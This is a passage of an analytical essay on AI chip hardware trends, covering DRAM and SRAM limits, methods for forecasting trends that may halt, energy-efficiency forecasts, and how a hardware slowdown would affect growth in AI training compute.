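Wing reports that low-precision computing rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, rose only 11-fold. But inference has not necessarily fallen behind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing. The inference figure comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips, so these seem to have more than kept up with raw computing.

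If DRAM density hardly improves, designers can still add memory, but only by buying more DRAM. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips consumed over 90% of HBM production in 2025. Little HBM is left to divert from other products, so to supply more, manufacturers will have to build factories or convert ones that make other kinds of DRAM.

Higher spending accounts for a large part of the growth in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2024. Even if memory cells stop shrinking, spending can keep growing for as long as companies can find the money.

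The growth in performance per dollar also came in bursts. It was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. When a measure depends on product launches, a flat year or two is weak evidence that its growth has ended.

### Keeping the data in SRAM

Another way around slow DRAM is to keep more data in SRAM, close to the arithmetic circuits. Designers can put most of the SRAM on a separate chip, made on an older node, and stack that chip on the processor. AMD already sells processors with stacked SRAM. In Semiconductor Engineering, Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence expects designers to keep a small amount of SRAM on the most advanced chip and move the larger memories elsewhere.

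Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel, but the cost of packaging and the difficulty of removing heat currently limit stacked SRAM to high-end chips. Daryl Seitzer of Synopsys thinks cheap mass-market versions are unlikely soon. Moving SRAM to an older node is also a one-time saving. Further layers add capacity, but each requires another chip.

Some inference chips keep most or all of a model's weights in SRAM. Cerebras makes this easier by using almost a whole wafer as one processor, which has room for far more SRAM than an ordinary chip. Nigel Drego of the chip designer Quadric says software can schedule data movements in advance because inference is predictable, so such chips can do without some of the fast caches that other processors need.

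Capacity is the main problem with replacing HBM with SRAM. TSMC's N2 memory block stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, so an 800-square-millimetre chip filled entirely with SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes. A Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Matching that would take about 76 such chips, with no room left on them for arithmetic, and holding a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 260 chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that SRAM costs more than 100 times as much per byte as DRAM.

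Such a system can still be worth buying if customers will pay for very fast responses. But it replaces DRAM, which is improving slowly, with SRAM, whose cell has stopped shrinking. Its makers can fit larger models only by using more silicon, storing numbers in fewer bits, or redesigning the models. Nandan Nayampally of Baya Systems similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering that every increase in model size meets a new barrier if the architecture stays the same. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar leave out Cerebras and Groq, another company known for SRAM-based inference chips, so they can't show whether these designs are improving faster than GPUs.

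### Three ways to forecast a trend that may end

A forecaster can extend a trend and add random error, as Farmer and Lafond do. If the growth rate comes from m years of data, a forecast τ years ahead has a standard error, in the natural logarithm, of

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the measured growth rate. For a trend that has grown 16-fold a decade for 20 years, with Farmer and Lafond's K of 0.24 for transistors, the standard error over the next decade is 0.93. About two thirds of outcomes therefore lie between 6-fold and 41-fold growth, and the chance of less than a doubling is only 1.3%.

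A random walk makes a decade with almost no growth too unlikely for a component that might halt, because it would require a long run of bad luck. Clock speeds stopped rising within about two generations and stayed flat. The method is more suitable for aggregates, whose parts slow at different times.

A forecast can also model the limit explicitly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (*Predicting GPU Performance*, 2022) fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress. They assumed that transistors could not shrink beyond roughly the size of a silicon atom. In their model, progress ends between 2027 and 2035, when GPUs perform 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

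It is too early to judge those dates. AMD's MI300X reached about 160 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2023, which is within the predicted range, while Nvidia's fastest chips have stayed just below it. Blackwell Ultra performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, well above the top of the range. This doesn't refute the model, which concerned 32-bit arithmetic. But because AI developers had moved to another measure, even an accurate limit on 32-bit performance would have been a poor guide to AI compute.

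The third method gives the trend a fixed chance of halting each year, so it doesn't require knowing where the limit is. With a 5% yearly chance, a trend lasts 20 years on average, which is plausible for a component, since clock speeds rose for about 25 years.

Suppose again that the trend grows 16-fold a decade. The chance of no halt in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The full 16-fold growth is therefore more likely than not, so the median forecast doesn't change.

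The average does change. The expected number of years of growth is

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ = 7.6,

so the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 16^0.76, or about 8. The chance of less than a doubling is 14%, because that happens if the trend halts in any of the first three years.

If the growth rate instead declined steadily to about half its original value over the decade, the geometric mean of total growth would also be about 8-fold, but the median would be the same as the geometric mean. The table compares the three cases, and the first and last include Farmer and Lafond's random error.

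| Forecast for ten years | Median | Geometric mean | Chance of less than a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, with random error | 16 | 16 | 1% |
| 5% yearly chance of a halt | 16 | 8 | 14% |
| Gradual slowdown, with random error | 8 | 8 | 6% |

A forecaster who publishes only a median would therefore give the same number for up to about 13 years ahead, whether or not the trend might halt. After that, a halt is more likely than not, and the possibility of one lowers the median growth over 20 years from 256-fold to 37-fold.

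The risk affects the median sooner when a product depends on several components. Suppose two components each make up half the cost, and each has an independent 5% yearly chance of halting. The chance that both last ten years is only 36%. Under the cost-share formula, this lowers the product's median growth from 16-fold to about 8-fold. The risk of sudden halts can therefore justify a lower central forecast for the product, even when each component will probably keep improving.

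A constant 5% risk is crude, because the risk should rise as a component approaches a known limit and fall when a replacement is ready. It also assumes that growth stops completely, although it often only slows. A reasonable compromise is to model limits for the components that engineers understand well, give the others a yearly chance of halting, and weight each component by its share of the cost. But these shares and the amount of memory per operation will change as designers respond, so the forecast will probably be too pessimistic.

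### A forecast of energy efficiency

In a 2021 reply to Veedrac, Jacob Cannell gave a 65% chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected only about a factor of two of the tenfold gain to come from better transistors, and the other factor of five to come from circuits for multiplying matrices at low precision. He also thought that moving data used more energy than switching transistors.

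Claude estimated a 2.9-fold gain after about four years for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. At that pace, the gain would reach about 6.4-fold by the end of 2028. Claude's own extrapolation was roughly 8-fold, which is also short of tenfold.

How the forecast scores depends on whether lower precision counts. If moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the operations per joule, the gain so far is about 5.8-fold, and the same extrapolations give 13-fold to 16-fold by 2028. Cannell's forecast included low-precision circuits, so counting them seems fair. On that basis, the tenfold gain is more likely than not, and the hundredfold gain still looks very unlikely. Forecasters should not extend that pace into the 2030s, because few bits are left to remove.

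### What a slowdown would mean for AI progress

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If spending kept growing at that rate but chips stopped improving, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4, so for now even a complete halt in hardware progress would have a fairly small effect.

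Spending can't grow at this rate for long. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $500 billion in five years. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving by 49% a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years. If that rate halved, it would take more than eleven. Hardware trends therefore matter much more once spending stops growing. The limit on spending is the best argument for expecting growth in AI compute to slow around 2030, though Epoch AI expects current trends to last until about then.

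Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* used physical limits to reach a similar date. It argued that transistors had less than a decade of shrinking left because heat would start to switch very small ones at random by about 2030 and lithography would reach its limit around 2029. It also cited OpenAI's finding that ten times as much compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11%. Fewer tenfold increases in compute would therefore slow progress unless better algorithms made up the difference.

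The Asterisk article's forecast for memory has already failed. DRAM bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, so Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 without making training far too slow. Training compute has more than tripled every year. The calculation extended the trend for conventional DRAM, but accelerators used HBM, and each additional accelerator adds its own memory. Asterisk did discuss HBM but expected cost and heat to limit it, whereas buyers accepted the cost.

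Others think physical limits are far away. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, cites an estimate that current chip technology can become about 200 times more energy-efficient. For further gains, it uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At room temperature, this limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation erases ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times more than today.

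At the pace Claude estimated, room for a 200-fold improvement would last about 20 years, and room for a three-million-fold improvement about 56. But a particular component can stall even when the limit on computing in general is distant. Charging a 6.5-femtofarad DRAM capacitor to 1.1 volts stores about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, more than a million times Landauer's minimum, yet DRAM progress has slowed. Although Landauer's limit allows for better computers, it is no reason to expect engineers to build them on schedule. Davidson and colleagues accept that progress could slow long before any physical limit.

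They also think better software could multiply the effect of the available compute by about 10¹³. They start from a guess that a future model, GPT-6, would need about 10⁵ times as much training compute as a human uses in a lifetime of learning, then multiply by 10⁴ to 10¹² for improvements over the brain. That range is too wide to give much guidance, but even a small part of the gain would outweigh any plausible slowdown in hardware.

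Whether software progress can replace hardware growth depends on how much compute AI researchers need for their experiments. If they need a great deal, a hardware slowdown will also slow algorithmic progress. Chip research relies partly on revenue from AI, so if spending on AI chips levels off, funding to overcome the next physical limit may level off too. AI systems that can do much of this research themselves would weaken both dependencies, and Davidson and colleagues expect them to speed up software and chip design together. The disagreement about AI progress after 2030 therefore depends more on how much research a fixed amount of computing power can support than on how small transistors can get.
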